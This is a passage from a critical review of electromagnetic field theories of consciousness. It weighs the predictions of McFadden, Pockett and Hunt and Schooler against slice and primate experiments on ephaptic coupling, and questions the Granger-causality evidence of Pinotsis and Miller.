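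Wiest describes the scans as direct physical evidence of a large entangled state in the brain. They bear on the presence claim, but so generally that they would hardly support any particular theory, since the proposed mediator could be in microtubules, in Posner molecules or somewhere not yet proposed. The correlations with sleep and memory don't establish dependence, because the experimenters observed the signal without changing the process behind it.

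## What electromagnetic field theories predict

The brain's electromagnetic field is already well documented, so McFadden and Pockett make predictions about which parts of it are conscious experience and what those parts do. They disagree on both questions.

### How McFadden's field would work

The field of a single neuron reaches very few others. McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, estimated that it can induce a voltage above the roughly 13 microvolts of random electrical noise in another cell's membrane only up to about 75 micrometers away. Roughly 200 neighbors in the same plane of cortex lie within that distance.

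Synchronous firing strengthens the field because overlapping fields add. The total field of N similar neurons grows with N when they fire together, but only with √N when they fire at random times, because their fields then mostly cancel. For 10,000 neurons, the total is about 10,000 times one neuron's field if they fire together and 100 times if they fire at random. McFadden therefore expects synchronized neurons to dominate the field, and the information they encode to dominate experience.

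McFadden also thinks that only a field can solve the binding problem. A neuron that helps recognize a face passes on its signal and is then free for new input, so no single physical thing holds all the information about the face. But the field at any point depends on all the charges around it at once. He calls this integrating information in space, whereas neurons and computers integrate it only in time, one step after another.

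This argument has a gap, because a single point in the field can't hold everything that the surrounding neurons encode. At any instant, the electric field at a point is three numbers, one for each dimension of space, and countless arrangements of charge would produce the same three. McFadden compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal, which a phone can pick up anywhere in a room, but the phone can do this because engineers encode the message as a rapid sequence in a signal strong enough to fill the room. If the information is instead in the pattern of the whole field, it is spread out in space, just as it is among neurons.

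In the last part of the theory, the field acts back on neurons through the voltage across their membranes. Recordings from animal cortex show fields of up to about 20 volts per meter. Membranes resist current far more than the fluid around them, so McFadden takes the field inside a membrane to be about 3,000 times stronger. For a membrane 5 nanometers thick, the change in voltage is

ΔV ≈ 3,000 × 20 V/m × 5 × 10⁻⁹ m = 0.3 mV

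A resting neuron needs tens of millivolts to fire, so a field this weak could influence only neurons that are already close to firing. McFadden (2002) estimated in a companion paper, *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is close enough.

He uses this small share to explain why most brain activity is unconscious. In his theory, consciousness is only the part of the field that passes its information to neurons that control speech and other actions or store memories a person can report later. A driver on a familiar road changes gear without noticing because the neurons involved are too far from their firing threshold for the field to affect whether they fire. When a child runs into the road, synchronous firing strengthens the field, some of those neurons move closer to threshold, and the driver takes conscious control.

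### McFadden's predictions

The table lists the eight predictions of the first 2002 paper and the main ones from 2020, with the evidence McFadden cited for each.

| Year | Prediction | Evidence cited | Known when he stated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Conscious stimuli change the field enough to influence motor neurons. | Neurons synchronize when animals perceive or attend to something. | Synchrony yes, influence no |
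| 2002 | Unconscious stimuli do not. | Brain responses shrink as people get used to a stimulus. | Partly |
| 2002 | More complex conscious thought goes with a more complex field. | EEG complexity rises in creative thinking and falls in coma. | Yes |
| 2002 | Agents that disrupt the interaction between field and neurons cause unconsciousness. | Anesthetics disrupt synchronous firing. | Synchrony yes, interaction no |
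| 2002 | Arousal is highest when the field can most easily influence neurons. | Brain responses are larger during attention and smaller in deep sleep. | Partly |
| 2002 | Everyday external fields hardly disturb the brain's field. | A power-line field of 1,000 V/m produces only 40 millionths of a volt per meter in the head. | Yes |
| 2002 | Field and neurons interact more strongly in more conscious species. | None | No |
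| 2002 | Consciousness behaves like a field, so firing patterns that produce the same field feel the same. | None directly | No |
| 2020 | Conscious information goes with synchronous firing. | Studies of monkeys and humans | Yes |
| 2020 | Structured external fields alter firing and thought. | Magnetic stimulation of the brain | Yes |
| 2020 | External fields help or hinder learning and memory. | Magnetic stimulation of the brain | Yes |
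| 2020 | Suitably shaped radio or microwave fields strengthen or inhibit responses to a stimulus. | None | No |
| 2020 | Computers that compute only through matter will never be conscious. | None decisive | No |

A known fact can still support a theory if rival theories have trouble explaining it. McFadden argues that the correlation between synchrony and awareness is such a fact, because neurons pass on the same information whether or not they fire together. But a neuron adds up inputs that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, so simultaneous signals are more likely to make it fire, with or without a field. McFadden replies that unconscious processing should benefit equally from this. His reply is fair, but it gives his theory only a small advantage, and he had started from the correlation.

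Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the finding that morphine makes neurons in brain slices more excitable. Under his fifth prediction, this should increase arousal, but morphine makes people drowsy. He also cites weaker EEG signals during loss of consciousness, although deep sleep and epileptic seizures produce large EEG waves. He explains this by arguing that regular waves carry little information. This is reasonable, but it means neither a strong field nor a weak one counts against the theory until somebody can measure the information the field passes to neurons.

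The eighth prediction could distinguish field theories from theories based on neurons. As McFadden states it, however, it can't be tested, because two different arrangements of charge never produce the same field everywhere. Anyone who knew the field at every point could calculate the charge density ρ from one of Maxwell's equations:

ρ = ε₀ ∇·E

where ε₀ is a constant. Different firing patterns can produce matching fields only at a distance or when fine details are blurred. McFadden would have to specify how fine a detail in the field can make a difference to experience.

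The radio-wave prediction also needs clarification. In 2002, McFadden explained that mobile phones don't affect thought because their frequencies are too high to interact with slow brain waves. In 2020, he predicted that radio or microwave fields should affect responses if they have the right shape, frequency and phase. The two statements are compatible if he means fast waves whose strength varies at the brain's slow rhythm, but he doesn't say so.

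His prediction about computers covers ability as well as experience. He argued that understanding language requires the spatial integration that a conscious field provides, and that ordinary computers therefore show no sign of general intelligence. AI systems running on ordinary chips, which engineers design to minimize field effects, now handle language and solve long, difficult problems. This is good evidence that such abilities don't require a field, even if brains use one. His claim that these computers have no experience remains untested because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

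### Pockett's layered pattern

Pockett proposes that a field's shape makes it conscious. Most of the cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Pyramidal cells have their cell bodies mainly in layers 2, 3, 5 and 6, and each sends a long dendrite up to layer 1. Signals that return from other parts of the cortex, known as feedback, arrive largely at synapses in layer 1. When these synapses are active, the fluid in layer 1 becomes negative, and the fluid around the cell bodies becomes positive in two bands, one in layers 2 and 3 and the other in layers 5 and 6.

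Layer 4 has almost no pyramidal cell bodies. It consists mainly of stellate cells, whose dendrites point in all directions, so their small fields should cancel, leaving a neutral layer between two positive layers, all beneath a negative surface. Pockett proposes that every conscious field has this structure, although some unconscious fields may have it too. She suspects that the thickness and position of the layers distinguish kinds of experience, such as sight and hearing, and that differences between neighboring columns of cortex distinguish one sight from another.

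Signals from the sense organs reach the cortex mainly through layer 4. In Pockett's theory, if the stellate cells there produce no measurable field, this first wave of activity produces no experience, and experience begins only with feedback. Pockett acknowledged that nobody had tested her assumption about layer 4. Recordings from visual cortex are a problem for it, because a flash of light quickly produces a strong inward current in layer 4, which physiologists routinely use to locate the layer. The first wave therefore does produce a field, although the neutral layer might still appear later, during feedback.

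Pockett arrived at this pattern by asking why people seem not to be conscious of initiating their own movements. The motor areas of the cortex lack a distinct layer 4, so she proposed that a conscious field needs this neutral layer. Her *Initiation of Intentional Actions and the Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (2011) relied partly on an experiment in which Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of awake surgical patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients want to move, or believe that they had moved when their muscles were still. Stimulating the premotor cortex made them move, but they firmly denied having moved. In 2012, she cited the same experiment as support for the layered hypothesis, but it isn't independent support because she had used it to build the hypothesis.

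### Four confirmed predictions and three untested ones

Pockett's seven predictions are listed below, each with an assessment of whether it would also follow from a theory in which experience comes from feedback between neurons and the electromagnetic field plays no role.

| Prediction | Status in 2012 | Would a neural feedback theory predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only areas that can produce the layered field can produce experience. | Pattern not yet measured | No |
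| 2. Sensory experience requires feedback to the primary sensory cortex. | Confirmed | Yes |
| 3. Experience correlates with firing in the areas that send the feedback. | Confirmed | Yes |
| 4. Those areas synchronize with the primary sensory cortex during feedback. | Confirmed | Probably |
| 5. External fields without a spatial pattern don't affect experience. | Confirmed | Yes, if they don't affect neurons |
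| 6. An external field with the opposite pattern erases the experience. | Untested | Only if it affects neurons |
| 7. Suppressing local field potentials without disturbing synapses erases the experience. | Untested | No |

There is good evidence that awareness needs feedback. In one experiment Pockett cites, a magnetic pulse to the primary visual cortex 80 to 100 milliseconds after a moving stimulus abolished awareness of the motion. By then the first wave of signals had passed through. But Pockett notes that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had long argued that feedback is necessary, and he didn't identify experience with a field.

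Pockett supports her third prediction with experiments in which monkeys saw a different image with each eye and reported which one they perceived. In early and middle visual areas, 60 to 80 percent of neurons responded to their preferred image whether or not the monkey perceived it. In two areas farther along, about 90 percent fired only when the monkey perceived it. She interprets the later areas as the source of the feedback. A simpler interpretation is that experience depends on activity in the later areas themselves, so the result doesn't favor her theory.

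Her fourth prediction is no more distinctive, because areas that exchange signals tend to synchronize. Her fifth would hold even if the brain's field had nothing to do with experience, as long as the external fields didn't disturb neurons. All four confirmed predictions are therefore about as likely to hold under a neural theory with feedback as under her field theory.

Pockett and McFadden both cite another finding that seems more favorable. When monkeys perceived a target, local field potentials in their early visual cortex changed but the firing of neurons there did not, as a field theorist would expect. However, local field potentials come mostly from synapses, so they also reflect incoming signals that don't make the receiving neurons fire. If those signals are the feedback that experience requires, a neural theory predicts the same result.

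The untested predictions are more informative. To test the first, Pockett suggested recording from 10 to 12 electrodes about 200 micrometers apart, to see whether the layered pattern appears in waking animals and disappears under anesthesia. Probes that record from all the layers at once now make this feasible. If the pattern were missing in awake animals, that would be strong evidence against her hypothesis. If it persisted under anesthesia, she could still argue that the pattern is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

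### Pain and the brainstem

Pockett's riskiest prediction, which follows from the first, is that structures below the cortex can't produce any experience because they lack the six-layered arrangement. She makes the same claim about the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the motor areas of the cortex.

Marshall Devor of the Hebrew University and Mark Baron of Harvard Medical School think the most basic form of experience arises in the brainstem, the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord. Part of their argument is that stimulating the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds but almost never causes pain (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*). *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (Baron and Devor, 2022) also points out that epileptic patients rarely feel pain in the auras that precede some seizures. Devor made the argument about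 stimulation in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007), five years before Pockett's prediction, but Pockett's discussion of subcortical structures doesn't address it.

Stimulating the cortex might fail to cause pain even if pain arises there. *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (Starr, 2026) notes that pain has no single dedicated cortical area. Pain might therefore require several areas to act together in a way that an electrode can't reproduce. Pockett can't easily use this defense, because she infers from the lack of experience during premotor stimulation that the premotor cortex doesn't produce experience. The same reasoning would put pain outside the cortex.

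Other evidence comes from children born without most of the cerebral cortex, who may recognize familiar people and react with apparent joy or pain. Starr cautions that behavior alone can't establish experience, and some of these children may also have working remnants of cortex. In rats, Devor's group injected tiny amounts of anesthetic into one part of the brainstem and made the animals profoundly unresponsive. This shows that the region is needed for wakefulness or responsiveness, but not that it produces experience. Dolan also mentions a patient who could still feel pain despite extensive damage to areas thought to process it. The patient could report the pain, but the remaining cortex might have produced it.

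Together, these findings make Pockett's prediction less likely but don't refute it. Clearly refuting it would require a credible report of experience from somebody without any six-layered cortex, and such a person probably couldn't speak. If her prediction failed, that would refute the layered hypothesis but not the broader idea that experience is a field. McFadden also listed the brainstem among the brain's unconscious areas in 2002, but his theory doesn't depend on this. By his definition, a field in the brainstem would be conscious if it passed its information to neurons that control actions.

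### Does the field cause behavior?

When Pockett published her theory in 2000, she thought it an advantage that fields can make neurons fire, since this would explain how consciousness causes behavior. She soon changed her mind because of the cube law, which makes a dipole's field much weaker at 5 millimeters than at 1:

E(5 mm) / E(1 mm) = (1/5)³ = 1/125

She calculated that the field from a dipole in the frontal or parietal cortex would have less than 1/100,000 of its original strength at the motor neurons in the spinal cord. Close to a large patch of synchronized cortex, the field falls off more slowly than the cube law predicts.

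Her argument about shape is stronger. She calculated that if the dipoles are 3 millimeters apart, nobody could recognize their pattern more than 2.5 millimeters above its source. A simple formula agrees with this. In tissue that contains no other sources, a regular pattern that repeats every λ millimeters shrinks with distance z by a factor of

e^(−2πz/λ)

If the pattern's spacing is 3 millimeters, about 99.5 percent of the pattern is gone at a distance of 2.5 millimeters. Pockett thinks the real spacing is closer to 1 millimeter, which would produce the same loss within about 0.8 millimeters. A conscious pattern can therefore affect only the neurons that generated it and their close neighbors. These neurons could then cause a movement through ordinary synapses, but Pockett argues that they could do this just as well without the field.

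Some of her criticism concerns a view McFadden had already clarified. In his first 2002 paper, he described fields influencing motor neurons directly, but in the companion paper he explained that the field probably acts on neurons in the cortex that initiate actions. He also replied that distortion doesn't matter as long as the same firing always produces the same change in the field around the receiving neurons. To explain effects over longer distances, he relies on relays of synchronized neurons, in which each group renews the field for the next.

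The relays weaken McFadden's argument that experience is unified because the brain has only one electromagnetic field. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, patients appear to have two separate streams of consciousness. McFadden explains that the cut interrupts the relays. If so, the single field isn't enough to unify experience, and much of the unity he attributes to the field depends on the fibers between neurons.

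Pockett avoids her own objection by denying that consciousness directly causes voluntary movement. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, brain activity began to build about 350 milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. She and Suzanne Purdy later found that this gap mostly disappeared when the movement followed a definite choice between two actions. She now relies more on experiments in which misleading people about when they had moved also shifted the time they reported deciding. These results show that people time their decisions poorly, but a person can misjudge when they made a decision and still have made it consciously. McFadden can also accommodate Libet's result by supposing that the early field is too weak to influence neurons and that people become aware of the decision only when the field is strong enough.

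The disagreement over whether the field influences neurons matters for testing because people report their experiences by speaking or moving. McFadden imagines a device that recreates, inside someone's head, the exact electromagnetic field present when a person sees a red apple. Unless the field influences that person's neurons, they can't report seeing the apple, even if they have the experience.

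Pockett's seventh prediction has a similar problem. She proposes a voltage clamp, an electrode system that measures the local field potential and injects current to cancel it as it arises. Patients could then report changes in their experience, such as whether their chronic pain had gone. But if the clamp left all neural activity unchanged, they would say the same things they would have said without it. If they reported a change, the clamp must have altered the activity of some neurons, and a critic could attribute the loss of pain to that alteration. Pockett could answer that the field normally acts on nearby neurons, but she would then have to separate the effect of losing the field from the effect of changing those neurons' activity.

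The two theories also disagree about external fields. McFadden thinks everyday fields don't affect thought because they barely penetrate the head or don't interact with brain waves. Pockett thinks they don't affect it because they have no spatial pattern, and the patterns in her theory ride on top of them "like a boat on an ocean". McFadden's theory therefore predicts that a uniform field would affect experience if it reached the cortex with the same strength and rhythm as the brain's own field, while Pockett's predicts that it would not.

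### The difficulties Pockett published

In 2002, Pockett described three difficulties with field theories, including her own. The first concerned behavior. The second was that nobody could measure a conscious pattern well enough to recreate it and see whether the experience returned. The third was that patterns recorded from the scalp or the brain's surface don't correspond one-to-one with what people experience. McFadden replied that he wouldn't expect such a correspondence, because most of the field is unconscious, but he conceded that the lack of a clear prediction here might count as a weakness.

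In a later update, *Difficulties with the Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, Pockett reported that researchers had found patterns that vary with experience in rabbits and cats but not in humans. She thinks the human patterns can't be detected from the scalp, which is plausible, since patterns that blur within a few millimeters would be lost before reaching it. Researchers could look for them using the electrodes that surgeons already place on the surface of the brain to locate the source of epileptic seizures, but when Pockett wrote, logistical problems had prevented this.

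The best-known animal patterns come from Walter Freeman's recordings of the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. In rabbits, the spatial pattern of electrical activity differed between odors and changed when an odor acquired a new meaning through training. This fits the idea that spatial patterns matter, but under Pockett's later hypothesis these patterns can't be experiences because the bulb isn't six-layered cortex.

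### Hunt and Schooler's resonance theory

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler proposed a broader theory in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (2019). They hold that all matter has some rudimentary experience, and that small centers of experience merge into a larger one when they resonate, meaning that they oscillate at a shared frequency. In the brain, electromagnetic fields could help connect them. The theory adds a limit on the size of a conscious system, which depends on how far a signal can travel during one cycle of the slowest shared oscillation:

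x = v/f

where v is the signal's speed and f the frequency. At 40 cycles per second, a signal moving at 10 meters per second covers 25 centimeters, more than the length of a brain. At 1 meter per second, it covers only 2.5 centimeters. Slowing the signals without changing the frequency should therefore make a conscious system shrink or split, which neither McFadden nor Pockett predicts. To test this, researchers would first have to establish which signals count, because a signal at the speed of light would give a limit of 7,500 kilometers. They would also need a way to tell how much of the brain belongs to one consciousness without assuming that the theory is true.

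## Whether the brain's own electric fields influence neurons

The idea that electricity in the brain does more than carry signals between neurons is much older than McFadden's and Pockett's theories. In the 1920s, the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that what people see depends on electric currents that spread through the visual cortex as they would through any continuous conductor. Experiments on monkeys and cats in the 1950s persuaded most neuroscientists that he was wrong, although they were weaker tests of his proposal than is commonly believed.

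### Köhler's currents and the attempts to disrupt them

Köhler thought the currents had roughly the same layout as the scene. *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* (Lindahl and Århem, 2016) cites his example of a person looking at an elephant, whose cortex contains a single connected region of activity, the "psychophysical elephant". In Köhler's account, a dense flow of current corresponded to a figure, and a sharp change in density to its outline.

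Köhler's main evidence was an illusion. People stared at a fixation mark while a figure was on the screen. When other figures replaced it, one of them looked smaller, paler and farther away than an identical one elsewhere. Köhler and Hans Wallach proposed that a prolonged current raises the resistance of the tissue it flows through, which distorts the currents of the next figure. Köhler also recorded steady voltages from the human skull. *From elements to perception* (Spillmann, 1999) reports that he hoped to find a counterpart of perception with the same form. Neither finding required his theory. Neurons that respond to one figure for a long time become less responsive, which could also cause the illusion, and voltages in the cortex during vision are compatible with any theory of vision.

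Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tried to short-circuit the brain's electric currents in 1951. They laid four thin strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and stuck gold pins into the visual cortex of another. Both monkeys had learned to find food by choosing between two metal plates, such as a red one and a green one, or one with an S and one with a cross. After the operation they chose about as well as before, though the monkey with the pins occasionally missed a small piece of food. Lashley concluded that these currents were not important for integrating information.

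Pockett's book *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000) calls Köhler's theory "remarkably prescient" and argues that no reputable journal would now accept Lashley's experiment. Lashley tested the monkeys only once and never measured whether the gold had changed the currents. It may have changed them very little. A metal pin disturbs a current flowing past it by a fraction of about (a/r)², where a is the pin's radius and r is the distance from its center, so the disturbance five radii from the center is only 4 percent. In salty fluid, gold also builds up a layer of charge on its surface within a fraction of a second, after which a weak steady current flows around the metal instead of through it.

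Roger Sperry and his colleagues ran a harder test in 1955. They made many cuts in the visual cortex of some cats, and in others they inserted tantalum wires or plates of mica, an insulator. The cats could still tell visual patterns apart. Metal and mica should disturb currents in opposite ways, so it is unlikely that a delicate electrical picture survived both intact. But the cats may have seen distorted patterns and still told them apart. People who experience Köhler's illusion see a square as smaller or lopsided but still recognize it as a square.

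Köhler never accepted these experiments as a refutation. Jones (2013), in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, defends him by arguing, with references to Libet and Pockett, that he attributed perception to fields as well as currents, and that the fields could have arched over the obstacles. This doesn't help much, because in tissue the current density J and the field E go together:

J = σE

where σ is the tissue's conductivity. An obstacle that reroutes the current also reshapes the field. The better defense is that nobody measured how much either of them changed.

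The experiments are even weaker evidence against Pockett's theory. Köhler's theory needed currents that spanned centimeters of cortex, and even crossed between its two halves, to keep the visual image unified. Pockett's patterns are millimeters across, so many of them could survive between the obstacles. She also doesn't assume that a pattern resembles what the person sees, and leaves experiments to determine which pattern goes with which experience. Pockett holds that the patterns are the experience, whereas Köhler said only that images are "associated with" and "determined by" the currents.

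### How a field changes a neuron's voltage

Physiologists had another reason to lose interest in fields. John Eccles had long argued that neurons signal to each other electrically, but by 1952 his own recordings had shown that at least some synapses in the central nervous system use chemicals. Pockett thinks Eccles's colleagues then became too dismissive of electrical interactions between neurons. Bernard Katz and Otto Schmitt had already shown in 1940 that activity in one invertebrate nerve fiber can influence the fiber next to it without a synapse. Neuroscientists now call this ephaptic coupling.

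The physics is simple. Take a pyramidal cell 1 millimeter long, lying along a field of 1 volt per meter. The fluid at one end of the cell is 1 millivolt more positive than the fluid at the other. The inside of the cell conducts electricity too, so its voltage tends to settle between the two. The voltage across the membrane therefore rises at one end and falls at the other, by at most

ΔV ≈ EL/2 = (1 V/m × 0.001 m) / 2 = 0.5 mV

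where L is the cell's length. Because the inside of the cell also has some resistance, the real shift is smaller, typically 0.1 to 0.3 millivolts at the cell body. In a field of 3 volts per meter, which is realistic for a healthy cortex, that makes 0.3 to 0.9 millivolts. McFadden's figure of 0.3 millivolts is at the bottom of this range, but he got there by assuming a much stronger field and considering only the thickness of the membrane.

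A shift this small matters only to neurons that are already close to firing. Lindahl and Århem estimate that a resting neuron would need a field of at least 50 volts per meter, even under the most favorable conditions. When a neuron's voltage is already climbing toward the threshold, a small push changes when it gets there:

Δt ≈ ΔV / (dV/dt)

If a neuron's voltage is rising by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond and the field adds 0.3 millivolts, the neuron fires about 3 milliseconds early. Half a cycle later, when the field has reversed, the neuron fires late. A rhythmic field can therefore shift spikes toward one phase of its cycle without increasing the number of spikes.

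Random noise in a neuron's membrane can be larger than this, but the field pushes thousands of similar cells in the same direction at once. If each cell has 2 millivolts of independent noise, averaging over 10,000 cells reduces the noise to 0.02 millivolts, while the shift from the field remains 0.3 millivolts. The synapses between those cells can then amplify the effect.

### Experiments in slices of brain

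In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested whether weak electric fields influence neurons in slices of ferret visual cortex. They kept the slices alive in a fluid that made the neurons alternate between active and silent periods, then applied a weak electric field and varied its strength. A field of 0.5 volts per meter was enough to shift the slice's rhythm toward the field's. This was weaker than the fields of 2 to 4 volts per meter that they measured in living ferrets during a similar rhythm.

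Experiments that impose a field on neurons leave open whether the tissue's own field has the same effect. To test this, Fröhlich and McCormick recorded the activity of a brain slice and used it to control the applied field in real time. The slice's rhythm became stronger and more regular when the applied field reinforced the one the neurons would produce, and weakened when the applied field opposed it. This is good evidence for a feedback loop between field and neurons.

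In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues tested how electric fields affect single cells. They surrounded pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex with a dozen electrodes, some to produce a field and others to record. The field changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, yet it strongly influenced when the neurons fired. The effect was clearest for fields that fluctuated fewer than eight times per second. This is a problem for theories that tie consciousness to rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, although a weaker effect at that rate might still matter in a large group of cells.

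A 2024 paper by Anastassiou, Koch and others reduces this difficulty by comparing several types of neuron in slices of rodent and human cortex. Excitatory pyramidal cells followed both slow and fast fields, while the inhibitory cells, which fire more quickly, mainly followed fast ones. The field shifted the membrane voltage of all types similarly, so the differences came largely from how readily each type fires. The same field can therefore affect the timing of some cells while barely affecting that of their neighbors.

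In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang and others in Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University studied slow waves that travel through slices of mouse hippocampus at about 0.1 meters per second, without using an artificial field to carry them. The waves continued when the team blocked chemical synapses, and they still crossed from one half of a slice to the other after the team cut it in two and put the halves back together. According to Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, an opinion article by the resonance theorist Tam Hunt, the effect mostly disappeared when the halves were 400 micrometers or more apart. Reviewers found the result so unusual that they had the team replicate it twice before publication.

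Diffusing chemicals are an unlikely explanation for this. A potassium ion would need about 2.5 seconds to diffuse across a gap a tenth of a millimeter wide, while a wave moving at 0.1 meters per second would cross it in a millisecond. Chiang and colleagues also slowed or blocked the waves by applying a weak field against them. Köhler had cited older experiments by Libet and Ralph Gerard in which frog brains kept working after similar cuts. But the field's influence is local. It fades within 400 micrometers and can reach farther only through relays of the kind McFadden proposes.

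Hunt goes much further, estimating that ephaptic effects could have an information density up to 125 billion times higher than that of synaptic firing, though he says this is only a potential. He cites a measurement that ephaptic effects travel through gray matter about 5,000 times faster than neural firing, and cubes this number because the brain has three dimensions. The calculation doesn't work, because the amount of information in a field depends on how many different patterns it can form and how quickly they change, and the brain's field changes only as quickly as the currents that produce it.

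The hippocampal result also complicates an experiment that Libet proposed in the 1990s. He thought experience was a non-physical field arising from the whole cortex, and he suggested testing this on a patient who was about to have a piece of sensory cortex removed. Surgeons would first cut the piece's connections to the rest of the cortex and then stimulate it. If the patient still reported sensations, Libet argued, the isolated piece must be contributing through the conscious field. The work of Chiang and colleagues would allow a more ordinary explanation, that the piece could electrically influence neurons across the cut, and those neurons could produce the report.

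### Monkeys holding a location in memory

Slices lack most of the brain's normal connections and have no experiences to report. Dimitris Pinotsis of City St George's, University of London and Earl Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have looked for ephaptic coupling in animals performing a task. Their paper *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023) analyzed recordings from two macaques. In each trial, a monkey saw a target in one of six directions, remembered it for 750 milliseconds, and then looked toward where it had been. The monkeys had arrays of 32 electrodes, 0.4 millimeters apart, in two areas that help control eye movements, the frontal eye fields and the supplementary eye fields.

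The electrodes recorded local field potentials. Pinotsis and Miller then calculated the electric field in two steps, starting with a model of the neurons' activity:

dV/dt = −V/τ + K∗f(V) + U

V is the average membrane voltage at each place, τ determines how quickly V decays, f converts voltage into firing, K describes the connections between places, and U is random input. They fitted K to the recordings. In the second step, they treated the tissue as a bundle of parallel fibers in a conductor. They used V to calculate the voltage in the fluid just outside the neurons, then used that voltage to calculate the field.

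In 2022, they had applied this method to the frontal eye fields alone. The calculated field differed between remembered locations, and it was more similar from trial to trial than the calculated neural activity. They suggested that the field acts like "guard rails", keeping the activity of individual neurons on a stable course even though different neurons take part each time. But averaging alone would produce some of this stability, because the field at any point combines the currents of many neurons and so should vary less than the individual currents do.

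The 2023 paper tested for influence in two ways. The first was to add ephaptic coupling to the model, by letting the outside voltage contribute to V inside the function f, and see whether the model then fitted the recordings better. It did for four of the six remembered locations in the frontal eye fields and two of the six in the supplementary eye fields. The model without ephaptic coupling did better for the rest. Pinotsis and Miller think the new model overfitted in those cases, since it predicted field effects that changed the activity by up to 200 percent in one area and 600 percent in the other. They may be right, but a model that does better in only half of its comparisons has weak support. Even in that half, the extra term could represent something other than a field effect. The outside voltage is calculated from V, so adding it has the same form as adding another set of connections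 between nearby neurons.

### Does the field predict activity because it causes it?

The second test produced a much stronger result. It used Granger causality, a method from economics that asks whether knowing one quantity improves predictions of another. Normally, researchers use the past of both quantities to predict the future of one. Because electric fields spread almost instantly, Pinotsis and Miller replaced time with space. They went along the row of electrodes at a single moment and asked whether the field at the places already passed helped to predict the activity at the next place. The strength of the influence is

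GC = ln(prediction error without the field / prediction error with it)

where the errors are variances. For one remembered location, the average strength from field to activity was 7.83, and from activity to field only 0.04. The other locations gave similar results. Pinotsis and Miller concluded that the field drives the neurons.

A strength of 7.83 means that including the field reduced the prediction error by a factor of about 2,500. That is far too much for an influence that shifts membrane voltages by a fraction of a millivolt. A simpler explanation is that the calculated field at each place depends on the activity on both sides of it, so it already contains information about the activity at the next place.

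A small example shows how this works. Let the activity at successive places be a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, all random and independent. Let the "field" at each place be the average of the activity there and at its two neighbors:

fₙ = (aₙ₋₁ + aₙ + aₙ₊₁) / 3

This field has no influence on anything. Yet anyone who knows it, together with the activity up to place n, can calculate the activity at the next place exactly:

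aₙ₊₁ = 3fₙ − aₙ − aₙ₋₁

The next value of the activity is unpredictable without the field. But the activity adds almost nothing to predictions of the field made from enough of the field's own past values. The analysis would therefore show an enormous influence of the field on the activity and almost no influence in the other direction. The model Pinotsis and Miller used is more complicated, but it also calculates the field by combining activity from neighboring places, so the same imbalance should appear whether or not the field influences the neurons.

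The test used activity from the version of the model without ephaptic coupling, to avoid assuming the influence it was meant to detect. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the result harder to believe. In that version, the activity produces the field and the field does not affect the activity, yet the analysis still found an overwhelming influence of the field. The recordings used to fit the model may have introduced traces of real coupling, but the analysis cannot separate them from the relationship built into the model. The obvious check is to run the same analysis on simulated neurons that are known not to respond to fields. If the strength again comes out near 8, the original figure is not evidence of influence.

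Pinotsis and Miller also make a theoretical argument based on synergetics, a theory of how order arises in complex systems, in which slowly changing quantities control faster ones. They argue that the brain's field is slow because physicists treat it as quasi-static. But the currents at each moment determine a quasi-static field with no noticeable delay, so the field has no slow pace of its own and changes whenever the currents do.

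Pinotsis and Miller also found that the two brain areas seemed to share a memory code only in their electric fields. They compared how the two areas represented the six locations, using a scale on which 0 is a perfect match. The areas scored about 0.5 for the fields, 0.3 for the neural activity and 0.2 for the recorded voltages. The fields matched worst, but only their match was statistically significant. Because every comparison used the same six locations, closer matches would ordinarily be more significant, so this result needs an explanation before it can support a special role for fields.

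The newest study, Pinotsis and Miller's *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity* (2026), examined recordings of single trials from the same kind of memory task and again found that the field influenced neurons more strongly than neurons influenced the field. The strength of the coupling also rose and fell with the power of the brain's rhythms from one trial to the next. "The larger the variability, the more evident the top-down organizing effects," they wrote, as quoted in MIT News' *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment*. But they calculated both the field and the power of the rhythms from the same recordings. When many synapses become active together, the recorded rhythm and the calculated field both grow, even if neither influences the other.

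MIT News also describes their broader hypothesis, cytoelectric coupling, in which electric fields alter the internal skeleton of neurons and so tune the neurons to oscillate together. Microtubules are part of that skeleton, but the hypothesis doesn't require them to hold quantum states.

To show that the brain's electric field influences neurons in a living animal, experimenters would have to change the field without changing anything else that affects when neurons fire. They could record the natural field in a small patch of cortex and cancel part of it with an opposing field, as Fröhlich and McCormick did in slices, while measuring when the neurons fired. Shared synaptic input could not explain a change in timing, because the synapses would be receiving the same signals as before.

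### A result that rival theories also predict

The slice experiments are strong evidence that fields of natural strength can affect when neurons fire, but how much they do so in a waking brain is still unclear. *CEMI vindicated?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, reports that McFadden cited the work of Fröhlich, McCormick and Anastassiou, and an earlier experiment on rat hippocampus, as support for his theory. The post accepts that field effects are too well supported to ignore and probably help neurons work together, but finds no good reason to place consciousness in the field.

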